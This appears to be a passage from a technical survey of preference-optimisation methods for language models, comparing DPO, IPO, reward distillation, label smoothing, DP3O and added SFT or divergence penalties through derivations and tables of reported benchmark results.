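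*CompassDPO* (2026) tests smoothing and noise correction on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety preferences. The researchers flipped between 0% and 30% of the training labels and evaluated the models on clean data. With both methods, performance fell more slowly than with plain DPO, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. The paper's own method did better, although papers usually report good results for the methods they propose.

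### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace the constant with a reward model's estimate of how much better one answer is. A developer first trains a reward model $r$ in the usual way, scores both answers in every pair once, and then trains the policy with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the reward model's scores. If the "reward model" simply gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, the target is $\beta h = 1$ and the method reduces to IPO. So IPO is a form of reward distillation in which the scores contain no information beyond the label.

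When a real reward model sets the targets, a near-tie gets a small target and a clear preference gets a large one. The distillation pairs need no preference labels, so a developer can generate and score as many new pairs as the budget allows. The reward model can be larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if the pairs cover every possible answer and the rewards are finite, the policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the KL-penalised RLHF objective with that reward. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

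The policy will also copy the reward model's mistakes. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues use an ensemble of reward models and a pessimistic objective, which favours policies that improve on the reference even under the least favourable model in the set. They compute the distillation loss for every reward model on each small batch, keep the lowest value, and add a forward-KL penalty that favours policies near the reference. The choice of ensemble matters a lot, because a small set may not contain any good reward model, while a very varied one will include some model that penalises almost any change, which leaves the policy close to where it started.

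### How far can the policy move before it reaches the target?

A finite target for the margin can still be very large. The following table compares the methods at a coefficient of 0.1 ($\tau$ for IPO and $\beta$ for the others) on a pair with one label. The last column gives $e^h$, the factor by which the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases relative to the reference model.

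| Method | Target margin $h$ | Gain over the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 5 | 148 |
| Hinge loss | 10 or more | At least 22,026 |
| Reward distillation, reward gap of 2 | 20 | 485 million |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 22 | 3.5 billion |
| DPO and noise-corrected DPO | Infinite | Unlimited |

As explained earlier, margins this large need not change what a model writes. A target has little influence on a policy whose margin stays far below it. At $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO reaches $h = 22$ only once its loss on the pair has fallen to 0.105. If a run ends well before that, smoothing mostly makes its updates smaller.

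Methods are also hard to compare at equal coefficients, because the amount of permitted movement then differs along with the loss. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would need $\beta = 0.44$ to match IPO's target of 5. Raising $\varepsilon$ tightens the target only weakly, because the dependence is logarithmic. Even $\varepsilon = 0.3$ leaves the target at $h = 8.5$ when $\beta = 0.1$.

### Tests on a handful of answers

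Azar and colleagues also tested IPO on the three-answer dataset that led DPO to put all the probability on a. They report that IPO did not become this greedy when the regularisation was strong. With a uniform reference, the exact IPO solution at $\tau = 1$ gives the answers a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so the policy stays fairly close to the reference. At $\tau = 0.1$ the probabilities are 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001. The coefficient therefore controls how far the IPO policy moves from the reference, but a developer still has to choose a value large enough to restrain it.

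A second test in the paper is meant to show that DPO removes an unobserved answer while IPO keeps it, but the test is not usable as printed. The dataset has one label for a over b and one for b over a, and never includes c, the unobserved answer. Both losses then depend only on the difference between the scores of a and b, so c's score receives no gradient. With a uniform reference, the two labels also balance, so neither method moves the policy away from the reference. The preprint and the published paper give the same dataset, so any misprint is in both.

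The published version adds a test with four answers. The first three form a cycle in which the first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% preference. That explanation is incomplete, because if the data compare all pairs equally often, setting the gradient of the DPO loss to zero shows that the fitted scores must rank answers by their average win probability. The average is 0.69 for the fourth answer and 0.50 for the first, so a fully trained DPO policy should also favour the fourth. An uneven sample of labels or incomplete training might explain the reported difference.

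### What a finite target leaves open

IPO has a unique solution only if the dataset's distribution covers every answer the reference model can give. Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers and data on only two. If the first always beats the second and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is at its minimum whenever the first answer is 148 times as likely as the second, whether the third has a probability of 1% or 99%.

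A language model can produce any sequence of tokens, so no preference dataset meets the condition for uniqueness. Even among the compared answers, if A beats B and C beats D for the same prompt, the loss fixes the ratios of A to B and C to D, but not the ratio of A to C. This is consistent with the Pythia experiments described earlier, where IPO models could still drift far from the reference. Reward distillation has the same gap when it uses only the original pairs, but developers can narrow it by adding more pairs for the reward model to score.

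Fisch and colleagues identify another oddity, which arises when answers appear in several comparisons. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and nobody has compared a with c. IPO can then meet both targets exactly, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the margin of a over c is $5 + 5 = 10$. Adding a label for a over c should strengthen the case for a. Instead it lowers that margin to 6.7, because the new label has a target of 5 of its own and pulls the two answers together. For a chain of $n$ answers with a target of $T$ per pair, their Proposition 7 gives the margin between best and worst as

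$$(n-1)\,T \;\text{ with neighbouring pairs only}, \qquad \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,T \;\text{ with every pair}$$

With ten answers, the full set of consistent comparisons cuts the margin from $9T$ to $1.8T$. Fisch and colleagues present this as a weakness of the squared loss. In a small test, they found that DPO with a forward-KL penalty was almost unaffected by the extra label.

The result looks less damning when compared with IPO's own objective. If every pair is compared once, the average win probability of the best of $n$ answers is $(n-1)/n$ higher than that of the worst, so the ideal IPO margin is $(n-1)/(n\tau)$, the smaller of the two values. The margin from neighbouring pairs alone was too wide because such a dataset breaks IPO's assumption that both answers are independent draws, and the extra labels correct it. Still, training on an arbitrary collection of comparisons may produce margins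 that depend as much on which pairs the dataset includes as on what annotators prefer. Most preference datasets use each answer only once, so the effect is probably rare in practice.

### Training on misleading length

Fisch and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an informative target beats a constant one. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The longer summary won in 61% of cases, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. Every label agreed with the oracle, but the selection of pairs could make short summaries look better or exaggerate the advantage of long ones.

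They compared six methods, all starting from a small PaLM 2 model after SFT:

| Method | Source of the target | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Binary labels | No |
| IPO | Constant | No |
| p-DPO | Binary labels | Yes |
| d-DPO | One reward model | No |
| dp-DPO | One reward model | Yes |
| e-DPO | Five reward models | Yes |

e-DPO used five reward models, each trained on a subset of the same training data in which the longer answer was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ for the DPO variants and seven of $\tau$ for IPO, and used validation data to choose among them. They then used the oracle to measure how much each policy's summaries improved on the SFT model's.

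All the methods improved on the SFT model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won in at most half of the training pairs, the three methods that used reward models did significantly better than both DPO and IPO, and e-DPO was generally the best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, d-DPO was the best, and again significantly better than DPO and IPO. IPO's finite target therefore did not protect it from the misleading data.

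In a simplified analysis, p-DPO's penalty gives each pair a finite margin, but p-DPO showed no benefit over the reward-model methods. In a separate check, adding the penalty reduced both the fall in the preferred answers' probability and the rise in KL. The penalty therefore did restrain the policy, but not enough to make up for training on raw labels.

Although a separate reward model learns from the same biased pairs, it probably helps because it generalises better from the labels than a policy's implicit reward does. Early stopping, which partly protects reward models in ordinary RLHF, can't fully explain the benefit, because these reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs, or more than six passes through the data.

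The e-DPO ensemble worked because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the misleading feature and built reward models with different length biases. During training, the best match for a policy trained on pairs that favoured short summaries was mostly a reward model trained on pairs that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from several checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset can't easily build the ensemble that worked.

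The use of an oracle may also have favoured distillation, because a reward model can probably recover another reward model's judgements more easily than human ones. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no bias and Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the judge, the advantage nearly disappeared. DPO beat the SFT model on 64.2% of prompts, d-DPO on 65.6% and e-DPO on 65.8%. In direct comparisons with DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while d-DPO won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. The rest were ties. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 65% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

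### Probabilities as soft labels

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, combine label smoothing with a reward model. Their method, DP3O, gives each pair its own degree of smoothing. A separate preference model estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred answer really is better, and the loss mixes this estimate with the recorded label:

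$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -s\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad s = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

The target is $\beta h = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is finite for any $\alpha$ below 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the method is plain DPO. At $\alpha = 0$ it uses only the model's estimate, so $\hat p = 0.8$ gives a target of 1.39. With the same estimate, $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the target to 2.20.

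With $\alpha = 0$ and a Bradley–Terry preference model, DP3O and d-DPO have the same target but penalise deviations from it differently. If the preference model's reward gap is 8 and the policy's is 6, d-DPO's squared error is 4. For DP3O the mismatch is tiny, because the two gaps correspond to preference probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.9975. DP3O therefore pushes the policy less strongly to match the exact size of large reward gaps, which labels determine poorly.

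Since the preference model learns from the same pairs as the policy, it can't add information about what annotators prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference model helps because it is harder to overfit. They randomly flipped labels and trained both models with the same backbone and optimisation settings. The policy, used as an implicit preference model, memorised the random labels, while the explicit preference model stayed at chance. They attribute the difference to the output layer, which produces one score per answer in the explicit model and a score for every token in the vocabulary in the policy. That may be part of the reason, but a backbone with billions of trainable parameters could in principle memorise the labels with either output layer, so longer training might change the result.

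According to the theory behind DP3O, replacing hard labels with true preference probabilities reduces the random variation in the loss, but using estimated probabilities adds the preference model's errors, weighted by $1-\alpha$. A poor preference model can therefore make DP3O worse than DPO. In line with this, the policy improved less when the soft labels came from an implicit preference model than when they came from an explicit one.

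The controlled test used Pythia 2.8B, trained on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The test was repeated with 30% or 45% of the labels flipped. The table shows the average of the win rates against the base model's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers. For comparison, it includes iterative DPO, which generates new answers and labels them with a preference model over three rounds.

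| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Noise correction (rDPO) | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Reward distillation (d-DPO) | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in every column, although it has a finite target and DPO doesn't. Noise correction beat DPO only at a flip rate of 30%, which matches its assumed rate of $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Among the methods that use a fixed dataset, those with pair-specific targets did best.

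The methods weren't equally tuned. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for every method and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for both smoothing and noise correction. At the start of training, this $\varepsilon$ makes each pair's gradient 0.4 times DPO's under smoothing and 2.5 times DPO's under noise correction. The smoothed policies may simply have learned less, unless the optimiser compensated. Training also lasted only one epoch, or about 73 updates with the reported 4,700 training prompts and a batch size of 64. DPO's lack of a finite target should do most harm late in a long run, so this experiment tests the quality of the training signal more than protection from overfitting.

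Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. They took baseline results from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, so most of the comparisons below are between runs from separate studies. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama |
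|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 14.4% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Hinge loss (SLiC-HF) | 10.9% | 12.3% | 33.7% | 48.8% |
| d-DPO | 16.6% | 17.3% | 24.2% | 41.8% |
| DP3O | 17.6% | 19.3% | 23.5% | 43.3% |

DP3O had the highest AlpacaEval 2 scores. The paper describes DP3O's lead on Mistral as 2.5 points over the strongest baseline, but that is its lead over DPO. It leads d-DPO by only 1.0 point. IPO and the hinge loss did worse than DPO on both models, so a constant target did not help here.

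Finite targets don't reliably preserve existing skills either, judging by the mathematics scores. DP3O and d-DPO lost less than DPO but still scored below the SFT model, and IPO halved Llama's score. Only the hinge-loss models improved, probably because SLiC-HF's supervised term directly raises the probability of good answers, rather than because of the hinge itself.

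## Does protecting the probability of preferred answers help?

DPO can use the same kind of supervised term that probably helped the hinge-loss models at mathematics:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answers, weighted by $\alpha$. It directly opposes likelihood displacement, because it rises when preferred answers become less likely. In experiments it has helped a lot on reasoning problems with checkable answers, but little or not at all on general chat.

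### What the SFT term changes

Recall that a DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Write $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ for the weight of that step. With the SFT term, the step becomes $c\,(g_w - g_l) + \alpha\, g_w$, and the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \propto (c+\alpha)\|g_w\|^2 - c\, g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \propto (c+\alpha)\, g_w \cdot g_l - c\,\|g_l\|^2$$

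In the earlier example, $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, so plain DPO lowered the probability of both answers. With the SFT term added, the preferred answer's probability rises if $\alpha$ is above $c/4$. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ is 0.05, so $\alpha$ must be above 0.0125. If $\alpha$ is above 0.04, the rejected answer's probability rises too, because the two answers share so much text. As the margin grows during training, $c$ shrinks while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so the SFT term gradually comes to dominate the update.

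The SFT term also determines where the probability goes. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the earlier example of three answers, which have reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and a single label marking the first as preferred to the second. The DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to the unjudged third answer, but with the SFT term, only $(1, 0, 0)$ minimises the loss.

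But the probability of the rejected answer still falls to zero, and the margin still grows to infinity. The SFT term is also minimised only when the preferred answer has a probability of 1, so one label is enough to make the policy always give that answer. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the true rewards of the compared answers are 1 and 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator would choose the worse answer 38% of the time, and training would then converge on it. The SFT term therefore prevents the overfitting in which preferred answers disappear, but the policy can still overfit in the ordinary way, by memorising them.

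### Deriving the term from a worst-case reward

Researchers had added SFT terms to preference losses before anyone had a theory of why they should help. Liu and colleagues supply one based on pessimism. Their policy must do well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{D}(r)\Big\}$$

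Here $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the usual logistic loss of the reward function on the preference pairs, $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline source of answers. The baseline is necessary because preference data identify only differences in reward. If the policy assigns high probability to an answer that no annotator judged, the minimisation can give that answer a low reward without increasing $\mathcal{L}_D$, so there is no benefit in making that answer more likely.

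The SFT term appears after a few steps. Under some conditions on the set of reward functions, one can swap the maximum and the minimum. The inner problem is then the KL-penalised objective from RLHF, whose best value for a given reward is $\beta \log Z(x)$. What remains is to minimise

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y') + \beta \log Z(x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_D(r)$$

over reward functions. Now substitute $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, as in the derivation of DPO. The two $\log Z$ terms cancel, $\mathcal{L}_D$ becomes the DPO loss, and the bracket becomes $-\beta \log \pi(y' \mid x)$ plus a constant. If the baseline answers are the dataset's preferred answers, this is the SFT term with $\alpha = \eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

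Their theorem compares the trained policy with any target policy that the data cover well enough. Write $e_r(y,y')$ for the error that a reward function $r$ makes about the true difference in reward between two answers. The coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{target}},\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[e_r(y_1,y_2)^2\big]}}\right\}$$

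and the theorem requires it to be finite. In other words, a reward function that is nearly right on the dataset's pairs must also be nearly right when it compares the target's answers with the baseline's. This is a partial coverage assumption, because the data need not cover bad answers that the target never gives. If the true reward also lies in the set of reward functions, and all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then with high probability the target's average reward exceeds the trained policy's by at most

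$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{target}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the set of reward functions. Four times as much data halves the bound.

The constants are too large for the bound to be informative about real datasets. With $R = 5$, the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,300. Even if $C$ and $\iota$ were both 1, it would take about 30 million pairs to bring the bound below 5, the largest gap possible. The proof sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight of the SFT term should shrink as $1/N$, but Liu and colleagues chose $\eta$ by validation. The assumption of bounded rewards also caps $\beta h$ at $R$, so the analysis excludes the unbounded margins that are possible when a language model is trained on the practical loss.

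The derivation still shows that imitating well-covered answers is a form of caution about uncovered ones. Liu and colleagues add that $\beta$ changes only the size of DPO's gradient on a pair, whereas the SFT term changes its direction.

### Results on general chat

Liu and colleagues tested the method by repeating the training of two public chat models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They used $\eta = 0.005$ for both, which by their formula adds only 1% to DPO's initial upward push on the preferred answer. The added push equals DPO's only once $\beta h$ reaches 5.3. The preferred answers still ended with clearly higher log-probabilities than under DPO.

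The gains in quality were less clear. GPT-4 preferred the RPO model's answers to the DPO model's on 56% of held-out prompts for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Only 150 examples remained after the researchers removed unusable judgements, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

Two other groups have since tested the same SFT term. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, used the same Gemma starting model and dataset of about 7,000 pairs as Liu and colleagues. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B with five weights for the term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and found that 0.03 worked best. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

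| Study | Starting model | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 24.3% | 26.1% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a raw win rate near 22% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. None of these differences is large compared with that error, although testing both models on the same questions removes some of the noise. The Llama result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the weight by its score on AlpacaEval 2. Llama's raw win rate, which isn't corrected for length, was 21.9% both with and without the term. The untrained Gemma model scored 8.4% in one experiment and 4.9% in the other, so the two set-ups can't have been identical. Together, the two Gemma experiments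 suggest that the term made no real difference on that dataset.

Chen, Li and colleagues were mainly interested in combining the SFT term with protection against wrong labels and long answers. For each pair, their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \omega(|y_w| - |y_l|) + s\big) + \lambda s - \eta\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x), \qquad s \ge 0$$

where $\omega$ controls the length correction and $s$ is an estimate of how corrupted the label is, chosen to make the loss as small as possible. The effect of $s$ is to cap the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the gradient at $\lambda$, which limits the influence of pairs that the policy ranks firmly against the label. It doesn't limit the margin on pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

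Combining the SFT term with the length and label corrections scored 7.6%, compared with 7.3% for the length correction alone and 7.0% for the label correction alone. No run used both corrections without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether the SFT term contributed anything. The combined run also used an $\eta$ one-tenth of that in the run with the SFT term alone.

The theoretical contribution is an error bound that still shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when some labels are corrupt, provided the total corruption is small. However, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$, and with rewards between 0 and $R$, the best $s$ is then always zero. The correction for corrupt labels is therefore never active in the range the theorem covers, so the bound shows that the loss tolerates a little corruption but doesn't show that the correction helps.

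### Results on reasoning problems

The strongest evidence for the SFT term comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). They had Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) write up to 30 step-by-step solutions to each training problem. They then paired solutions that reached the correct final answer, as preferred answers, with solutions that did not, as rejected answers. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term, using $\alpha = 1$ and dividing the log-probability by the length of the solution.

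This division by the number of tokens matters when comparing weights across papers. For a 200-token solution, a weight of $\alpha = 1$ on the per-token average is equivalent to a weight of 0.005 on the total.

The table compares one round of training on the benchmarks GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
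|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Removing the SFT term lowered accuracy by 11 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, where DPO alone gave no improvement over the starting model. On ARC-Challenge the drop was only 2 points. Running SFT before DPO didn't make up for the missing term, and on MATH it lowered accuracy further. SFT alone also did worse than the combined loss, and Pang and colleagues suggest this is because it raises the probability of wrong solutions too. When they trained only on correct solutions to the GSM8K problems, the probability of wrong solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two look alike. The DPO loss is needed to separate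 them, and the SFT term is needed to keep the correct ones likely.

The log-probabilities support this account. On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under DPO alone but more likely when the SFT term was added. The margin kept growing in both cases, as expected, since the SFT term does not limit it. Three more rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%, but Pang and colleagues did not test those rounds without the term.

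These tasks suit the SFT term unusually well. The preferred solutions had been checked against the correct answer, so they were nearly always worth imitating (less so on ARC-Challenge, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time). The model had also written almost all of them itself. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed for answers from other models, or how their method would perform on general instructions with no single best answer. The chat results above suggest that the term helps little on such instructions.

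### Penalising only a fall

A constant SFT term keeps pushing a preferred answer up even after it has become more likely than it was under the reference. Other methods step in only when it has lost probability. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), puts a penalty inside the logistic loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, write it as

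$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h - \lambda\, d\big), \qquad d = \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

so $d$ is the fall in the preferred answer's log-probability, or zero if it has risen. Their own budget-controlled regulariser moves the penalty outside the logistic loss and tolerates a fall of up to $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h) + \lambda \max(0,\; d - \delta)$$

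The next table shows the loss on one pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 10, for different changes in the preferred answer's log-probability. The SFT term is measured as the change from its starting value.

| Loss | Rises by 2 | Falls by 2 | Falls by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.31 | 0.69 | 4.02 |
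| Budget-controlled, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 4$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 6.31 |

DPO-Positive's penalty is easier to offset than the table suggests. Because the penalty is inside the logistic function, a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can cancel it out. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 100, the DPO-Positive loss is only 0.02. Chen, Liu and colleagues similarly object that DPO-Positive can still overfit when preferences are nearly unanimous. In their runs, however, a strong setting ($\lambda = 5$) kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

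The budget-controlled penalty doesn't depend on the rejected answer. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its push on the preferred answer is more than ten times DPO's, so it acts almost as a floor on that answer's probability. Neither method stops the rejected answer's probability from going to zero, so the margin can still grow without limit.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, constrain both answers together. They begin by showing that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, $S_x$:

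$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Unlike a true KL divergence, this sum can be negative, so making both answers less likely can improve the objective. Asadi and colleagues prove that if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as an answer in the dataset, the best policy reduces the dataset answer's probability to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference value. Most datasets have only two answers per prompt, so this condition will usually hold.

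This may help explain displacement, but it can't fully explain it. The ordinary RLHF objective has no such incentive yet leads to the same DPO loss, so the loss alone can't determine which of the two optimal policies training will approach.

C2-DPO limits how far the probability that the policy gives to the two answers can move from its value under the reference. The simplest such constraint would hold their combined probability fixed. Starting from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the policy could then move to $(0.9, 0, 0.1)$ but not to $(0.001, 0, 0.999)$. This would block the drift to unjudged answers without training the policy to imitate anything, although the margin could still grow without limit. Asadi and colleagues report better scores than DPO and several other baselines on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions, for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

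### What protection costs

Preventing any fall in the likelihood of preferred answers can make a model worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct with many hyperparameter settings and plotted the win rate against the log-likelihood of the preferred answers. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and then declined, much as Rafailov and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had found. They therefore allow the likelihood to fall within a budget.

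They also compared the methods directly, on answers that each model generated and a 70B model ranked. The methods included SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and CPO, which in their implementation is SimPO with an SFT term. The scores are win rates judged by Mixtral 8x7B, so they aren't comparable with the AlpacaEval results above.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral |
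|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.6% | 25.0% | 71.4% | 56.7% |
| DPO | 73.1% | 67.8% | 80.5% | 71.8% |
| DPO with budget | 74.4% | 67.4% | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 54.2% | 41.3% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| SimPO | 85.3% | 61.1% | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| SimPO with SFT term (CPO) | 79.7% | 48.6% | 83.4% | 71.1% |
| SimPO with budget | 85.9% | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |

DPO-Positive lost most of DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT term lowered SimPO's score in three of the four columns. But when an 8B model ranked the answers instead, the SFT term raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 66.8% to 82.9%. Across all the datasets, models and benchmarks in the study, SimPO did better without the term in nine of twelve comparisons.

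The budget mostly avoids reducing quality, but it does little to improve it. Adding it to DPO changed scores by about 1 point or less, while adding it to SimPO lowered Mistral's Arena-Hard score by nearly 8 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small benefit, and argue that the budget gives the same quality with a smaller fall in likelihood and makes results less sensitive to hyperparameters. The smaller fall could be useful if it also protects skills that win rates don't measure, but they did not test this.

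A strong SFT term does more harm when the preferred answers are poor. A preference label shows only that one answer was judged better than the other. If the model already writes better answers than both, the DPO loss can still improve it by using the difference between them, but the SFT term trains it to imitate an answer worse than its own. When a label is wrong, the SFT term trains the model to imitate the worse answer of the pair. The style of the preferred answers can also cause problems. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that the SFT term steadied training on image tasks but could cause overfitting on simple examples. In counting tasks, for example, accuracy dropped when models gave the final number before counting step by step.

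The theory behind the term doesn't require it to imitate the preferred answers. Liu and colleagues note that the baseline could also be the starting model's own answers. The term would then train the policy to keep doing what the starting model already does well, instead of imitating the best answers in the dataset, and it would equal a forward KL penalty up to a constant.

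## Does a different or additional divergence penalty help?

An SFT term becomes a forward KL penalty when it trains on answers generated by the reference model. More generally, a developer can add a penalty to the DPO loss for distance from the reference model, or derive a new loss from an objective with a stricter penalty than KL. An added penalty can determine where the probability goes, which the DPO loss does not. A stricter divergence has made training much more robust to long runs and small values of $\beta$, but in the most direct test it barely beat DPO at DPO's best setting.

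### Reverse KL on fresh samples

DPO lost RLHF's check on the policy's own answers, and the simplest repair is to put it back:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Song, Swamy and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). It uses the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the current policy during training, and these answers don't need to be labelled.

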